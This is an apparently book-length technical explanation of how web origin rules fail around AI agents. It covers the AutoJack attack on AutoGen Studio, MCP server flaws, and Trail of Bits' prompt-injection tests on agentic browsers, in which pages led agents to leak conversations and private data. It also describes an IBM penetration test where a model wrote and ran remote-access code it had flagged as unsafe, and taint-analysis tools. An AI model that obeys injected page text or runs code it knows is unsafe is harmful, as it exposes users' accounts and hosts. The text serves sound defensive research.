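When a user logs in to a website, the site usually gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of text that the browser sends back with later requests to that site. The site treats a request with the right cookie as the user's, so the user doesn't have to type a password on every page. But the cookie identifies the browser that sent the request and doesn't show who wanted it sent.

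Many pages contain scripts, which are small programs that the browser runs. Without restrictions, a script on a recipe page could request the user's mailbox, the browser would attach the mailbox's cookie, and the script could read the messages. The same-origin policy prevents this. An origin is the combination of a scheme (such as `https`), a host name and a port, which is a number that identifies one service on a computer. Two addresses have the same origin only if all three match:

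| Address | Same origin as `https://shop.example/cart`? |
|---|---|
| `https://shop.example/help` | Yes |
| `http://shop.example/cart` | No, the scheme differs |
| `https://pay.shop.example/cart` | No, the host name differs |
| `https://shop.example:8443/cart` | No, the port differs |

A script can read data from its own page's origin. It can also send many kinds of request to other origins, but the browser blocks it from reading the response unless the other origin allows it.

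The same-origin policy stops a page from reading another site's responses more reliably than it stops the page from sending requests that the other site will act on. If a site changes the user's email address as soon as a request arrives, a page on another site can send that request and do harm without reading the response. This attack, called cross-site request forgery (CSRF), works because the site's developer has assumed that the user meant to make any request that carries their cookie. The usual fix is to require the request to include a secret value that only the site's own pages contain.

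WebSockets are an exception to the policy. A WebSocket is a connection that stays open so that a page and a server can exchange messages at any time. The browser lets a page open one to another origin without checking whether the server allows it. It adds an `Origin` header, which names the page's origin, and leaves the server to refuse the connection, as *WebSocket CORS Errors* explains. If the server's developer didn't know this, the server may accept connections from any page on the web.

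### Trust in local connections

Developers run many services on their own computers, such as databases and test versions of websites. These services usually listen on `localhost`, a name for the computer itself, whose usual address is 127.0.0.1. The operating system delivers connections to `localhost` internally and other computers can't make them, so each one comes from a program on the same computer.

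Many local services treat any connection from the same computer as the owner's. Langflow's automatic login relied on this assumption, which is reasonable if the owner started every program on the computer and each one does only what the owner wants. Browsers have never met the second condition, because they run strangers' scripts, which can send requests to `localhost`.

An agent makes it more likely that a web page's script will send requests to services on the local machine. A person mostly chooses which pages to open, but an agent may follow a link from a search result, an email or another page. It often uses a headless browser, which has no window, so nobody sees what it loads. If that browser runs on a developer's computer, scripts from the pages it opens run on the same machine as the developer's services.

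Some agents also have tools that fetch a web address without a browser, and the same-origin policy doesn't apply to them. Suppose a hosted agent has such a tool and a user asks it to summarise `http://localhost:8080/`. The handler then contacts a service on the hosting company's own machine that the user could not have reached directly, which is called server-side request forgery (SSRF). To prevent this, the handler should check the destination rather than the text of the address, as with file paths. It should look up the IP address for the name, refuse local and private addresses, and connect to exactly the address it checked. It has to do the same after every redirect.

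### AutoJack

In June 2026 Microsoft published a report on AutoGen Studio, a web interface for trying out agents built with the company's AutoGen framework. AutoGen's introduction to the program describes it as a research prototype that is unsuitable for production and listens on `localhost` by default. A development version could start MCP servers in response to requests sent over a WebSocket.

The researchers wrote a small agent that summarises web pages and ran it on the same computer as AutoGen Studio. They gave the agent the address of a test page. When its browser opened the page, a script on the page connected to AutoGen Studio, which then started the Windows calculator. The researchers named the technique AutoJack.

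The model did nothing wrong by opening a page that the user had asked it to summarise. The script then carried out the rest of the attack without any tool call to AutoGen Studio. Better resistance to prompt injection would help only if an attacker had to trick the agent into visiting the page. Microsoft concedes that its prompt injection filter can catch that trick but does not intercept the script.

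AutoGen Studio started the program because its design relied on three assumptions.

#### Local origins are friendly

According to Microsoft, the WebSocket accepted only connections whose origin was `http://127.0.0.1` or `http://localhost`, on the assumption that a page with a local origin was one of the developer's own. Microsoft argues that this assumption fails when a browsing agent runs on the same computer, because anything the agent loads gains a local identity. It recommends requiring a login for every powerful service, even for callers on the same machine.

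#### Another component checks identity

AutoGen Studio has an optional login feature. A shared component checks requests before they reach their handlers, but it can't easily check WebSockets. The developers therefore exempted certain groups of addresses, including all those for MCP, and expected the handlers to make their own checks, but the MCP handler never did.

Turning on AutoGen's login feature protected ordinary requests, but the MCP WebSocket stayed open to everyone, whichever login method the operator chose. An operator had little chance of noticing, because ordinary requests were protected and the notes on the feature in AutoGen's change history describe WebSocket connections as needing a login token once it is on.

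The maintainers fixed this by removing MCP from the exemptions, so those requests now go through the normal login check. Two other groups of addresses are still exempt, and their handlers must do the check themselves.

#### Launch settings come from the interface

The WebSocket handler read the launch setting from the connection request. This would have been harmless if only AutoGen Studio's own interface could open the connection, since the user would have entered the setting there. The danger, as in the dispute over MCP's launch settings, was that someone other than the user could supply one.

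In outline, the handler changed like this:

```
# before
settings = request.launch_settings
start(settings)

# after
settings = saved_settings.take(request.session_id)  # refuse unknown IDs
start(settings)
```

The interface now submits the launch setting in an ordinary web request, and the server stores it under a random identifier. The WebSocket request contains only that identifier, which works once. A page that opens the WebSocket can no longer choose the program.

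This repair is strongest with login turned on, because otherwise the ordinary request that submits the setting has no login check either. The same-origin policy should still hinder an outside page, which presumably needs to read the identifier in the server's response. But the policy wouldn't stop a program that isn't a browser, such as a script that the agent runs with a code tool. Microsoft also advises developers to limit which programs can start as MCP servers, but doesn't list such a limit among the repairs to AutoGen Studio.

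#### Keeping the agent away from the service

Microsoft and The Hacker News (2026) both advise against running AutoGen Studio on the same machine as an agent that opens untrusted pages. If the two have to share a machine, The Hacker News recommends running them in separate containers or virtual machines. Each normally has its own `localhost`, so a page loaded in one can't use that address to reach a service in the other.

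Some of Microsoft's other suggestions would do less against this flaw. Microsoft recommends that AutoGen Studio listen only on `localhost`, which keeps out other computers, but AutoJack's connection came from the same computer. Microsoft also suggests running the browsing agent under a different user account as one alternative to a container. Accounts on one computer normally share `localhost`, so the page could still have connected and started the calculator under the developer's account. Microsoft also advises running AutoGen Studio under an account with few privileges, which would have limited what the new program could do.

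### Why did the origin check pass?

Microsoft's account of the origin check seems inconsistent with how browsers work. A page from `http://news.example` has the origin `http://news.example` on any computer, whether a person or an agent opened it. Running the browser locally makes the network connection local but doesn't change the page's origin, so a list that allowed only local origins should have rejected the page. Microsoft's report describes the script's origin as whatever site the agent visited and also as acceptable to the list, but an outside page can't fit both descriptions.

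The most likely explanation is that nothing applied the list to this WebSocket. The part of the handler that Microsoft published has no origin check. Microsoft labels the weakness "Missing Origin Validation in WebSockets", and none of the fixes it describes adds or changes such a check.

AutoGen Studio's list may have belonged to a different mechanism, though this is unconfirmed. AutoGen Studio uses FastAPI, a Python toolkit for web services, and FastAPI's *Middleware* describes a component that takes a list of allowed origins and tells browsers which sites may read a service's responses. Browsers enforce these restrictions, but not for WebSockets, so a developer could have a correct list and still have no protection for the MCP connection.

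Microsoft describes the demonstration as a controlled local one, so the test page may instead have come from a server on the same computer and had a local origin. The list could then have worked as designed, at least if it ignored port numbers.

If nothing enforced the list, the agent was not essential, because an outside page might also have reached AutoGen Studio from the developer's everyday browser. If the test instead depended on a local page, Microsoft showed less about outside pages than its report suggests. The login and launch-setting flaws are real in either case.

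Programs other than browsers could have bypassed even a working origin check. NATS's *Browsers and origins*, part of the manual for a messaging system, points out that a web page can't fake its origin, but other programs can send any origin or none. The NATS server skips its check when the origin header is missing. An origin list works well for deciding which web pages may connect through a visitor's browser, but it doesn't identify the caller, so a service that can start programs also needs a login.

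### Which packages contained the flaw?

Microsoft wrote that the affected code was "never included" in a release on PyPI, the public catalogue from which most Python users install software. Its researchers had inspected the stable version, 0.4.2.2, and found no MCP route. However, The Hacker News found the vulnerable handler in two pre-release builds on PyPI, 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2, so Microsoft's statement is correct only for the stable release.

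Microsoft's report is also inconsistent about which version contains the login exemption for MCP addresses. It places the exemption in "the version on PyPI", but its search of version 0.4.2.2 found no mention of those addresses. The code printed in the report may have come from one of the pre-release builds.

Probably few people were exposed. Python's installer skips pre-releases unless the user asks for one, and the only others affected were developers who built the program from source before the fix. Microsoft knew of no real attacks. According to AutoGen's change log, the fix entered the source code on 11 March 2026, but three months later PyPI still offered both vulnerable builds and had no package containing the fix. The project may not have had many people available to prepare a release, since its main branch shows only one other change between early October 2025 and 26 March 2026.

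### The same mistake elsewhere in MCP

MCP Inspector, the MCP project's own tool for testing servers, had a similar flaw in 2025 (CVE-2025-49596). It consists of a page in the developer's browser and a local proxy that starts the server under test. Before version 0.14.1, the proxy accepted requests without checking who sent them, on the assumption that only the Inspector's page would contact it. Another website the developer visited in an ordinary browser could therefore make the proxy start a program, even with no agent involved. The repaired proxy requires a secret token for each session and checks the origin of requests.

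MCP's software development kits have had related problems. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3483* covers a WebSocket component in the Python kit that accepted every connection without checking its headers. The flaw affected few people, since WebSockets have never been part of the MCP standard and developers had to add the component by hand. The kit's components for standard network connections could already check headers if developers configured them to.

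DNS rebinding can defeat the same-origin policy without WebSockets by exploiting the false assumption that a host name always leads to the same machine. The browser identifies an origin by its host name, but the name's owner decides which IP address it leads to and can change it. After a page from `news.example` loads from an outside server, the owner can point the name to 127.0.0.1. The browser still treats the origin as `news.example`, so the page's script can send requests to a local service and read the responses.

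A local server can protect itself by checking the `Host` header, which contains the hostname the browser requested. The header is `localhost` in a request meant for the local server, but still `news.example` in a rebound one. The software company PolicyLayer reports that MCP's TypeScript SDK included this protection but left it off by default until version 1.24.0, which enabled it for servers that listen on `localhost`. The Python and Java SDKs needed similar fixes.

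### Agents that carry text between websites

In AutoJack, a script on a web page reached a local service. An agent can also cross between sites itself, by reading a page on one and using what it read in a request to another. The same-origin policy was not designed to prevent this, because it restricts scripts and not the user, and a browser treats the agent's requests much like the user's own.

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (January 2026) examines browsers with a built-in agent. It divides the setting into four trust zones, each holding data that the others should not be able to use freely:

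- The chat context contains the conversation and everything the agent has read.
- Third-party servers run the model, so whatever enters the chat context usually ends up there as well.
- Browsing origins are the websites the user visits, each with its own private data.
- The external network is the rest of the internet, including pages and documents by strangers.

An agent's tools move data between these zones. Trail of Bits names four kinds of flow:

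| Flow | From | To | A tool that causes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | External network | Chat context | One that fetches a page or attaches a PDF |
| CTX_IN | Browsing origins | Chat context | One that reads the user's mail or browsing history |
| REV_CTX_IN | Chat context | Browsing origins | One that logs the user in to a site |
| CTX_OUT | Chat context | External network | One that opens a web address |

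Each flow has ordinary uses. An agent needs the first to summarise an article and the second to look up an order. The harm mostly comes from combinations that the separate tools' designers had no reason to consider.

#### What the tests found

Trail of Bits tried such combinations on several agentic browsers. INJECTION alone could put false statements in an agent's answers. After reading a prepared document, one agent told its user that Yuri Gagarin was the first person on the moon.

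Together with REV_CTX_IN, it let a web page log the user in to someone else's account. The user might then enter private information there, thinking the account was their own. In some browsers, a page could also fill the user's history with sites they had never chosen to visit.

INJECTION and CTX_OUT together leaked the conversation. Restricting the agent to approved websites didn't reliably prevent this, because looking up a site's name can carry information even if the site doesn't exist, and so can a search query.

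The most serious results also involved CTX_IN. The browsers attached the user's cookies to the agent's requests, so text on one site could lead the agent to fetch private data from another site where the user was logged in, then send it elsewhere. Trail of Bits compares this with CSRF. In both cases, the browser is a confused deputy that uses the user's login on behalf of a stranger. The developers had assumed that the user was behind every request the agent made.

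One leak required only a single site, Instagram. The researchers sent a direct message to an account, and when the account's user asked the agent for a summary, the agent collected names of contacts or pieces of other messages and passed them on. Any site that shows one user's words to another could have this problem.

Trail of Bits doesn't name the products, because their makers declined to coordinate on disclosure, and it doesn't give the number tested or how often each attempt worked. The results show that these leaks happen in real products, but not how common they are. The general argument depends more on the design, since any browser that shares cookies with its agent and lets it read pages written by strangers has all the flows needed for such a leak.

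#### Browsing without the user's logins

The quickest fix Trail of Bits proposes is to give the agent a separate browser with none of the user's cookies, history or stored data. The agent can then read public pages but can't fetch the user's mail or change anything in their accounts. The separate browser removes CTX_IN and REV_CTX_IN from the agent's browsing tools.

Isolating the agent in a separate browser also removes much of the reason to put it in a browser. Users could log in again there when a task requires it, but this is inconvenient and removes the protection for that site. Isolation does not keep the conversation private either, because the agent can still include parts of it in a request.

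Trail of Bits also considers showing users the exact text that a tool is about to add to the chat. This could expose instructions in a page's invisible parts, but the company expects few people to read long documents closely before accepting them.

### An origin rule for agents

For the longer term, Trail of Bits suggests extending the same-origin policy to agents. The browser would keep a list of the origins of all pages and attachments in the chat context. Call this set O. Before each request by the agent, the browser would apply one rule:

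- If O is empty, the agent may contact any address.
- If O contains exactly one origin, the agent may contact only that origin.
- If O contains two or more, the agent may not make any requests.

Each attached file counts as a separate origin. The last case is strict because nobody can tell which origin influenced a given request.

The rule would have stopped the leak between two sites. Once a stranger's page is in the context, O contains that page's origin, and the browser refuses the agent's request to the user's mailbox. The browser applies the rule outside the model, so it refuses the request even if the page has completely misled the model.

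Now suppose a user asks the agent to find out which of two shops sells a kettle for less:

| Request | O before the request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kettle page at `https://shop-a.example` | Empty | Allowed, and shop A joins O |
| Delivery costs at `https://shop-a.example` | Shop A | Allowed |
| Kettle page at `https://shop-b.example` | Shop A | Refused |

The agent never sees the second price. Neither shop has done anything suspicious, but the rule doesn't distinguish honest shops from hostile ones. If the user opens both pages and attaches them to the chat, the agent can compare the prices, but it can't put the cheaper kettle in a basket because O then contains two origins.

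Starting with a web search makes the problem worse. A search returns text from many sites, so Trail of Bits would allow a search only while O is empty and would count its results as several origins. Read literally, this means an agent can search for kettles but can't open any of the results. Even a purchase from a single shop could fail at the last step if the shop takes payment on another company's site.

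A developer could recover some of this by using a separate chat for each shop. Each chat would return only a price, and ordinary code would check that it is a number and compare the two prices. This works because the developer knows in advance what a valid price looks like, so it wouldn't work for comparing reviews, where the useful part is free text written by a stranger. For public prices, the separate browser without cookies is more practical because the agent can visit both shops and has no logins to misuse, though it wouldn't see member discounts.

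The rule also allows some leaks. If the only outside page in the chat comes from a hostile site, the agent may still contact that site, and the request could include something private the user typed earlier. Counting the user's own words as an origin would block this, but then O would never be empty and the agent couldn't open any page. The Instagram leak could also still happen if the agent can send messages, because the stranger's message, the user's contacts and the reply are all on one origin.

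Trail of Bits presents the rule as a direction for research and reports no trial of it. The rule wouldn't have prevented AutoJack. The agent could have visited the test page in its first request, when O was empty, and the rule restricts requests by the agent, not by scripts on the pages it opens. Only AutoGen Studio could have refused the script's connection, by requiring a login.

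## Auditing by listing assumptions and tracing arguments through code

Developers seldom write down their closed-world assumptions, so an auditor has to reconstruct them. One way is to list every argument and setting that an agent's tools use and answer five questions about each:

1. Who did the designer think would set it?
2. Who can set it?
3. What property does the code rely on?
4. Where does the code check that property?
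5. What happens if the property is false?

The developers can answer the first question but are a poor source for the second, because the auditor is testing their idea of who can set a value. It is better to trace the value backwards from the handler, through the dispatcher and the model, to everything the model reads. An input needs a repair if someone unexpected can set it and no check enforces the property. The answer to the fifth question helps the auditor decide which repairs to make first.

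### An invented example

Suppose a small library has an agent that looks after its website. Staff type requests into a chat window. The agent can read the site's files, run three commands that build and test the site, and fetch web pages to look for broken links. A settings file in the site folder lists the three commands.

| Input | Who the designer expected | Who can set it | Property the code relies on | Where the code checks it | If the property is false |
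|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `path` in `read_file(path)` | Staff | Staff, the model, and the author of anything the model reads | The path leads inside the site folder | Nowhere | The model receives private files |
| `command` in `run(command, folder)` | The model, choosing from the list | As for `path` | The command is one of the three | The dispatcher compares only the first word | An unexpected option may start another program |
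| `folder` in `run(command, folder)` | The model | As for `path` | The folder is inside the site folder | The handler resolves the folder and refuses any other | The command changes files elsewhere |
| `address` in `fetch(address)` | Staff | As for `path`, plus any website that redirects the request | The address belongs to a public website | The handler checks the first address but no redirects | The handler contacts a private service on the library's network |
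| The list of commands | The operator | The operator, and any program that `run` starts | Only the operator has edited the list | Nowhere | The agent can run any program |

The `folder` argument already has a sound check, although strangers can influence it. The other four inputs need work:

- `read_file` needs path containment.
- The dispatcher should compare the whole command with the list, which is practical when there are only three.
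- `fetch` should repeat its check after every redirect.
- The list of commands belongs in a file that the account running the tools can't change.

An auditor who read one handler at a time could easily miss the problem in the last row, because finding it requires noticing that `run` starts programs in the same folder as the settings file.

The method depends heavily on what the auditor knows. An auditor who has never thought about redirects will leave them out of the table, just as the designer left them out of the code. The method is also slow for an agent with hundreds of tools.

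### Two penetration tests

In a penetration test, security specialists attack a system with its owner's permission. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two tests that their team at IBM Research ran in 2025 on unnamed proprietary agents. Afterwards, the team asked the developers which protections they had put in place, and the answers would fit well in the table's second column.

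The first agent diagnosed bugs in software projects on GitHub. When a project's owner tagged a bug report, the agent read the report, examined a copy of the project and proposed a fix. People without permission to change the project could still write reports. The testers found that when a report contradicted the code, the agent often treated the report as correct. A false report could lead the agent to edit its copy of the project to match the report and then recommend a bad fix. A report could also lead the agent to run programs chosen by the report's writer on the hosting platform, where it could reach stored copies of other projects.

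The developers had relied on three assumptions:

| Assumption | Why it was false | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| An owner who tags a report agrees to whatever the agent does | A report can contain text that GitHub's normal view hides but the agent receives | Check each action against the user, the project and the task |
| A filter on commands keeps the agent from running other programs | Some permitted commands can start programs, and a match with the permitted list skipped the check for forbidden ones | Run all commands in a sandbox |
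| Cloud servers that were safe for ordinary applications are safe for agents | The monitoring didn't flag the agent's actions, because they came from a trusted internal service | Restrict the agent's network and storage access, and log what it does |

On the first assumption, the developers even said that users who tag a report are "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". That would be hard to justify even if the owner could see the whole report.

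The second product was a platform where customers built their own agents and could write tools for them in Python. Its designers saw it as a place to experiment and expected customers to add protections before using an agent for serious work. But the customers' code ran on the platform's servers from the start. The testers reached a command line there and found few limits on network access. Some files outlasted the session that created them, so one customer might have been able to read another's data. The fix is to isolate each customer's code and delete its storage when the session ends.

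The model offered little protection. When the testers asked it for code that would give them remote access to the server, it identified the code as potentially unsafe but wrote and ran it anyway. A debugging page also let customers run their tools with any arguments, without involving the model.

Two products are too few to show how common such flaws are, but they give some reason to doubt that stricter reviews inside companies catch these mistakes. The testers could read the first agent's source code, which sped up their work, though they think a determined outsider could have worked out much the same.

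Eykholt and colleagues also examined the February 2026 design of OpenClaw, the open-source agent platform. It was a real example of the case in the last row of the library's table. OpenClaw could reach its own code and settings, and its main session ran without a sandbox by default, so a prompt injection could in theory have switched off its protections.

### Following a value through five lines

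Part of this work can be automated with taint analysis, which traces whether untrusted values can reach a sink without passing a check. The places where untrusted values enter are called sources, and a value that comes from one is "tainted". Here is a handler that returns the beginning of a page from the library's website:

```python
def preview(name, length):
    length = int(length)
    title = name.strip()
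    page = os.path.join(SITE, title)
    return open(page).read()[:length]
```

An analyser can follow the values without running the code:

1. Both arguments come from a tool call, so `name` and `length` are sources.
2. `int` produces a whole number or an error. A whole number can't be a path, so the analyser can stop tracking `length`.
3. `strip` removes spaces from the ends of the name. The rest is unchanged, so `title` is tainted.
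4. `SITE` is a fixed setting, but joining it to a tainted value makes `page` tainted too.
5. `open` is a sink, and it receives `page`. The analyser reports the route from `name` through `title` and `page` to `open`.

In general, after a line such as x = f(y₁, …, yₙ), x is tainted if any of the y values is tainted, unless f is a check that suits the sink. A check for one sink may be useless for another. For example, quoting a value makes a shell treat it as plain text, but the value can still be a path to the wrong folder.

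A developer could fix `preview` by replacing `os.path.join` with `safe_join`, the containment function in MCP's Python SDK. The analyser would then have to recognise `safe_join` as a check, or it would raise a false alarm.

Deciding what counts as a check is difficult. *Agent Audit* (2026) describes an analyser that gives each finding a confidence score, starting at 0.90 inside a tool function and 0.55 elsewhere. The analyser multiplies the score by 0.20 if it detects a check, and it accepts `isinstance`, which tests a value's type, as a check. This makes sense if the type is a number, but a path to someone's tax return is a string. Testing for a string proves no more than a schema check does, yet the score still drops from 0.90 to 0.18.

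Agent Audit's taint analysis also stays within a single function. Handlers often pass their arguments to other functions, perhaps in other files. An interprocedural analysis can follow these arguments by marking a function's parameter as tainted when a call passes it a tainted value, and marking the call's result as tainted when the function returns a tainted value.

### Why ordinary analysers miss tool handlers

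An analyser has to know where untrusted values enter before it can trace them. In ordinary web software this is fairly easy, because popular frameworks have a standard way to mark the functions that answer requests. Hou, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Unsafe by Flow*, found much less uniformity when they looked at how 200 MCP servers connect tool names to handlers:

| How the server registers its tools | Python | JavaScript or TypeScript |
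|---|---|---|
| A label directly on the handler, or an equivalent one-line declaration | 54 | 30 |
| A separate call that registers the handler | 1 | 14 |
| One general function that receives every tool call and passes it on | 13 | 44 |
| Other or mixed methods | 32 | 12 |

An analyser that knew only the first method would cover 84 of the 200 projects. The third is harder to analyse, because the code that receives a call may look like this:

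```python
def handle_call(tool_name, arguments):
    return HANDLERS[tool_name](arguments)
```

The program looks up the function for each tool only when a call arrives, so an analyser has to find the `HANDLERS` list and match each tool to its function. If it can't, it may never treat the arguments as a source.

Hou and colleagues built an analyser, MCP-BiFlow, that works in three stages:

1. It finds the tools a server offers, using 10 registration patterns, and the code that passes calls to handlers, using 16 more. It then matches each tool to its own handler, so that one tool's arguments don't taint another's code.
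2. It marks sources and sinks. Tool arguments are sources, and operations such as running commands, opening files and querying databases are sinks. Text from outside, such as a web page, is also a source, and the tool's result is a sink for it, because that text may influence the model's next call.
3. It traces forwards from the sources and backwards from the sinks, and keeps the routes where the two meet. It then drops routes with an effective check.

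Most of this follows fixed rules. A language model helps only with doubtful cases, such as whether a particular check really blocks an attacker.

MCP-BiFlow found 30 of 32 known flaws in MCP servers, while four existing analysers found between 1 and 11. CodeQL, GitHub's analyser, found the fewest with its default rules, which don't describe MCP tools. The test contained only flawed servers, so it doesn't measure false alarms. One of the two flaws that MCP-BiFlow missed is the example the paper uses to explain the method. The analyser stopped tracking a value when JavaScript unpacked it into parameters with default settings.

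A further experiment supports the explanation about registration. When the researchers switched off the first stage, confirmed findings in their review set fell from 424 to 287, so about a third depended on that stage.

They also ran MCP-BiFlow on 15,452 public repositories, which produced 549 groups of similar alerts. Manual review confirmed 118 vulnerable routes in 87 servers. The first round of review rejected 216 groups, and in 122 of these the user's input didn't control where a request went. The final round was stricter because the team intended to report the flaws to developers, so some of the 431 groups it left out may have been real vulnerabilities.

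Of the 118 routes, 111 led to code execution, 5 to database queries and 2 to server-side request forgery. None was a path traversal. Path traversal is common in other studies of MCP servers, so its absence here probably reflects the team's decision to review the highest-risk alerts.

Two of the confirmed cases show how ordinary the mistakes can be:

- A text editor's `view` tool checked that a path was absolute and then put it into a shell command to list a folder. The developer had apparently assumed that an absolute path could only be a path, but it can also contain characters that a shell interprets. As with the search handler for "R&D", the fix is to leave out the shell.
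- A tool that retrieved security reports from a website ran part of each response as JavaScript in order to read it. This is safe only if the website never returns anything but data. A parser that reads data without running it would remove the risk.

### VIPER-MCP

Sun and colleagues built their system, VIPER-MCP, on CodeQL, adding 1,232 lines of queries that describe the sources, sinks and checks in MCP servers. VIPER-MCP's results suggest that CodeQL's poor performance in the other study came from its default rules rather than the way it traces values.

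VIPER-MCP covers three kinds of flaw: command injection (text in an argument runs as a command), server-side request forgery and path traversal. It analyses the code in two passes.

The first pass maps how values move through the program, including between functions. It treats the parameters of tool handlers as sources and uses a list of sinks with 274 entries for Python and 93 for JavaScript and TypeScript. For each kind of flaw, it looks for a route from a source to a sink with no suitable check on the way. Each alert gives the file and line but not the tool.

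The second pass fills that gap with what the researchers call anchor queries. One group of queries lists every function with its first and last line, and VIPER-MCP takes the smallest function that contains the alert's starting point as the handler. Another group traces the route again and records the functions where the route starts and ends. VIPER-MCP combines the two results into a short record of the tool, the kind of flaw and the line. If several tools could lead to the same flaw, it makes a separate record for each tool.

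A confirmation stage then tests whether an agent can trigger the flaw. VIPER-MCP starts the server in an isolated environment and monitors its sinks. One model writes requests in ordinary language, another acts as the agent, and the system revises the requests based on how far the values got toward the sinks. A finding in the large survey counted as confirmed only if the sink received the value and the test produced a visible effect.

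This stage revealed that models often replace strange arguments with ordinary ones before sending them, which code analysis alone could not show. In one server, a tool took a web address containing a project number and used the number in a file path. The developer had assumed that the value would always be a number, and at first it was, because the model replaced odd values. Later requests got an odd value through, and the handler opened a file outside its folder. The handler should have checked that the value was a number. A developer who tested this tool only through a model might well have concluded that it was safe.

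An audit's results also depend on which model the auditor uses. VIPER-MCP triggered flaws in up to 88 of 130 vulnerable servers when GPT-5.4-mini wrote and scored the requests, but in at most 2 when Claude Haiku 4.5 did, because Haiku refused to help.

Sun and colleagues ran the full system, with GPT-5.4, on 39,884 repositories. They confirmed 106 new vulnerabilities, which led to 67 CVE numbers. In a sample of 500 servers, the analysis took about 15 minutes per server on average, nearly all of it in the confirmation stage.

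#### How good are the error rates?

The paper reports a false-negative rate of 7.7% and a false-positive rate of 0% for VIPER-MCP. The false-negative rate comes from 130 servers with known flaws, of which it missed 10. But VIPER-MCP had discovered the flaws in 67 of those servers, so it was likely to find them again. The other 63 came from public databases. Sun and colleagues attribute the misses to kinds of flaw that VIPER-MCP doesn't cover, such as SQL injection, so all ten were presumably among the 63. That would make the miss rate on independently discovered flaws 10/63, or about 16%, which is still far better than the two other scanners, which missed well over half of the full set.

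To measure the false-positive rate, two experts audited 130 more servers and found no exploitable flaws of the three kinds. VIPER-MCP raised no alarm on any of them. A sample of this size can't rule out a small error rate. If the true rate were 2.3%, the chance of seeing no false positives would still be about 5%, since (1 − 0.023)¹³⁰ ≈ 0.05. The result also applies to the whole system, and the two passes would probably produce more false positives without the confirmation stage, which discards alerts for flaws it can't trigger.

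### From alerts to confirmed flaws

Earlier surveys relied on general-purpose scanners. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, the first large study of this kind, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 1,899 servers. They ran the scanner only on the 583 that had at least ten stars, GitHub's equivalent of a "like", and it flagged vulnerabilities in 42 of them (7.2%). The most common problem was passwords or access keys left in the code, while input validation problems affected only 0.2% of servers. Given what Hou and colleagues found later, that low figure probably reflects the scanner's limits more than the quality of the servers.

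Hasan and colleagues also used an MCP-specific scanner that checks for tool poisoning (tool descriptions that could mislead a model). It flagged 4 of the 73 servers it scanned (5.5%).

Other scanners produce far more alerts. *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) found at least one match in 191 of 222 popular Python servers (86%). Nobody confirmed these matches, and the most common type was missing authorisation, though many local servers omit authorisation on purpose. By comparison, Hou and colleagues confirmed flaws in 87 servers, less than 1% of those they analysed. The two figures measure such different things that neither is a good estimate of how many servers are vulnerable.

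Language models can also read code and look for flaws, without fixed rules about sources and sinks. Oliveira and Fiser, in *Hunt Them All*, tried this on more than 19,000 MCP repositories for the security company Trend Micro:

| Stage | Alerts left |
|---|---|
| A Gemini model looked for vulnerabilities | 17,558 |
| The same model reviewed the alerts and removed obvious errors | Just over 15,000 |
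| The researchers took a random sample | 2,287 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed the sample | 438 |
| People reviewed what was left | 93 |

The second check, in which the model reviewed its own findings, removed less than 15% of the first alerts, although the later stages suggest that the great majority were wrong. A different model was much stricter, but people still rejected almost four in five of the alerts it kept. In over half of the 438 alerts, the model had not taken the surrounding code into account. For example, it reported that an attacker could change a database through a tool whose users were already allowed to change it.

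From these results, Oliveira and Fiser estimate that about 770 repositories are vulnerable. They multiply 19,000 repositories by 4.1%, the share of sampled alerts that proved genuine. Because the 4.1% is a share of alerts, it should apply to the 15,000 alerts instead, which gives roughly 610 vulnerabilities. The number of vulnerable repositories would be lower still, because some contain several vulnerabilities. However, nobody checked the 1,849 alerts that Claude discarded or looked for flaws that Gemini had missed, so the true number could be higher.

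TrendAI's follow-up, *Stars Don't Save You*, counts 4,982 security issues in 2,259 of 9,695 servers and finds that neither popularity nor a directory's "verified" badge predicts fewer of them. The issues were identified in the earlier work, where most of the sampled alerts were wrong. The result is a reason not to rely on stars or badges, but it may partly reflect which servers trigger false alarms.

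### Rules that have no sink

Taint analysis works best when a bad value does something recognisable, such as starting a program. Many important rules aren't like that. Consider the shop's support agent, which should show customers only their own orders:

```python
def get_order(order_id):
    return db.query("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = ?", [order_id])
```

The question mark keeps the order number apart from the query, so nobody can use the number to change what the query does. Both Agent Audit and MCP-BiFlow accept this as a check. But the handler returns any customer's order to anyone who supplies its number. The repair, as before, relies on the customer's identity from the login:

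```python
def get_order(order_id, login):
    return db.query(
        "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = ? AND customer = ?",
        [order_id, login.customer])
```

An analyser can't detect that the first version is wrong, because the same code would be right for the shop's warehouse staff. The shop chose the rule "only this customer's records", and it appears nowhere in the program. Hou and colleagues exclude authorisation and business rules unless they show up as unsafe data flows, and Sun and colleagues leave logic flaws and login bypasses to future work.

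The manual table can catch this flaw. In answer to the third question, the auditor writes "the order belongs to the customer who is logged in", and in answering the fourth, finds that nothing checks this. Once someone has stated the rule, a developer can add it to an analyser, for instance by flagging every query on the orders table that doesn't use the customer's identity from the login. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) proposes a similar split, in which fixed rules cover a lot of code efficiently and a second layer supplies information missing from the code, such as which resources need protection.

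Using a model to read the code might get around the problem, since a model can infer what a shop would want, but TrendAI's count doesn't show whether this works. Only 8 of the 4,982 issues were authorisation bypasses. Models may rarely spot them, but the low number could also reflect the many servers that had no login and therefore no authorisation to bypass.

Tracing can miss other problems too. VIPER-MCP deliberately ignores tools meant to run commands, so it might report nothing about the library agent's `run`, which has the most dangerous row in the table. An analyser can also treat a faulty check, such as the Filesystem server's comparison of path prefixes, as sound. And when a model copies text from one tool's result into another tool's argument, there is no code to trace inside the model. MCP-BiFlow can report that outside text reaches the model, but it can't determine which tool the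 model will call next.

Finally, the source code may not match what is running. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a study of live MCP servers, points out that code analysis can't show whether a deployed server enforces access control or how its operator has configured it. If a login check is optional, an auditor who reads only the code can confirm that the check exists but not that anyone has turned it on.

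## Auditing by running tools on hostile inputs

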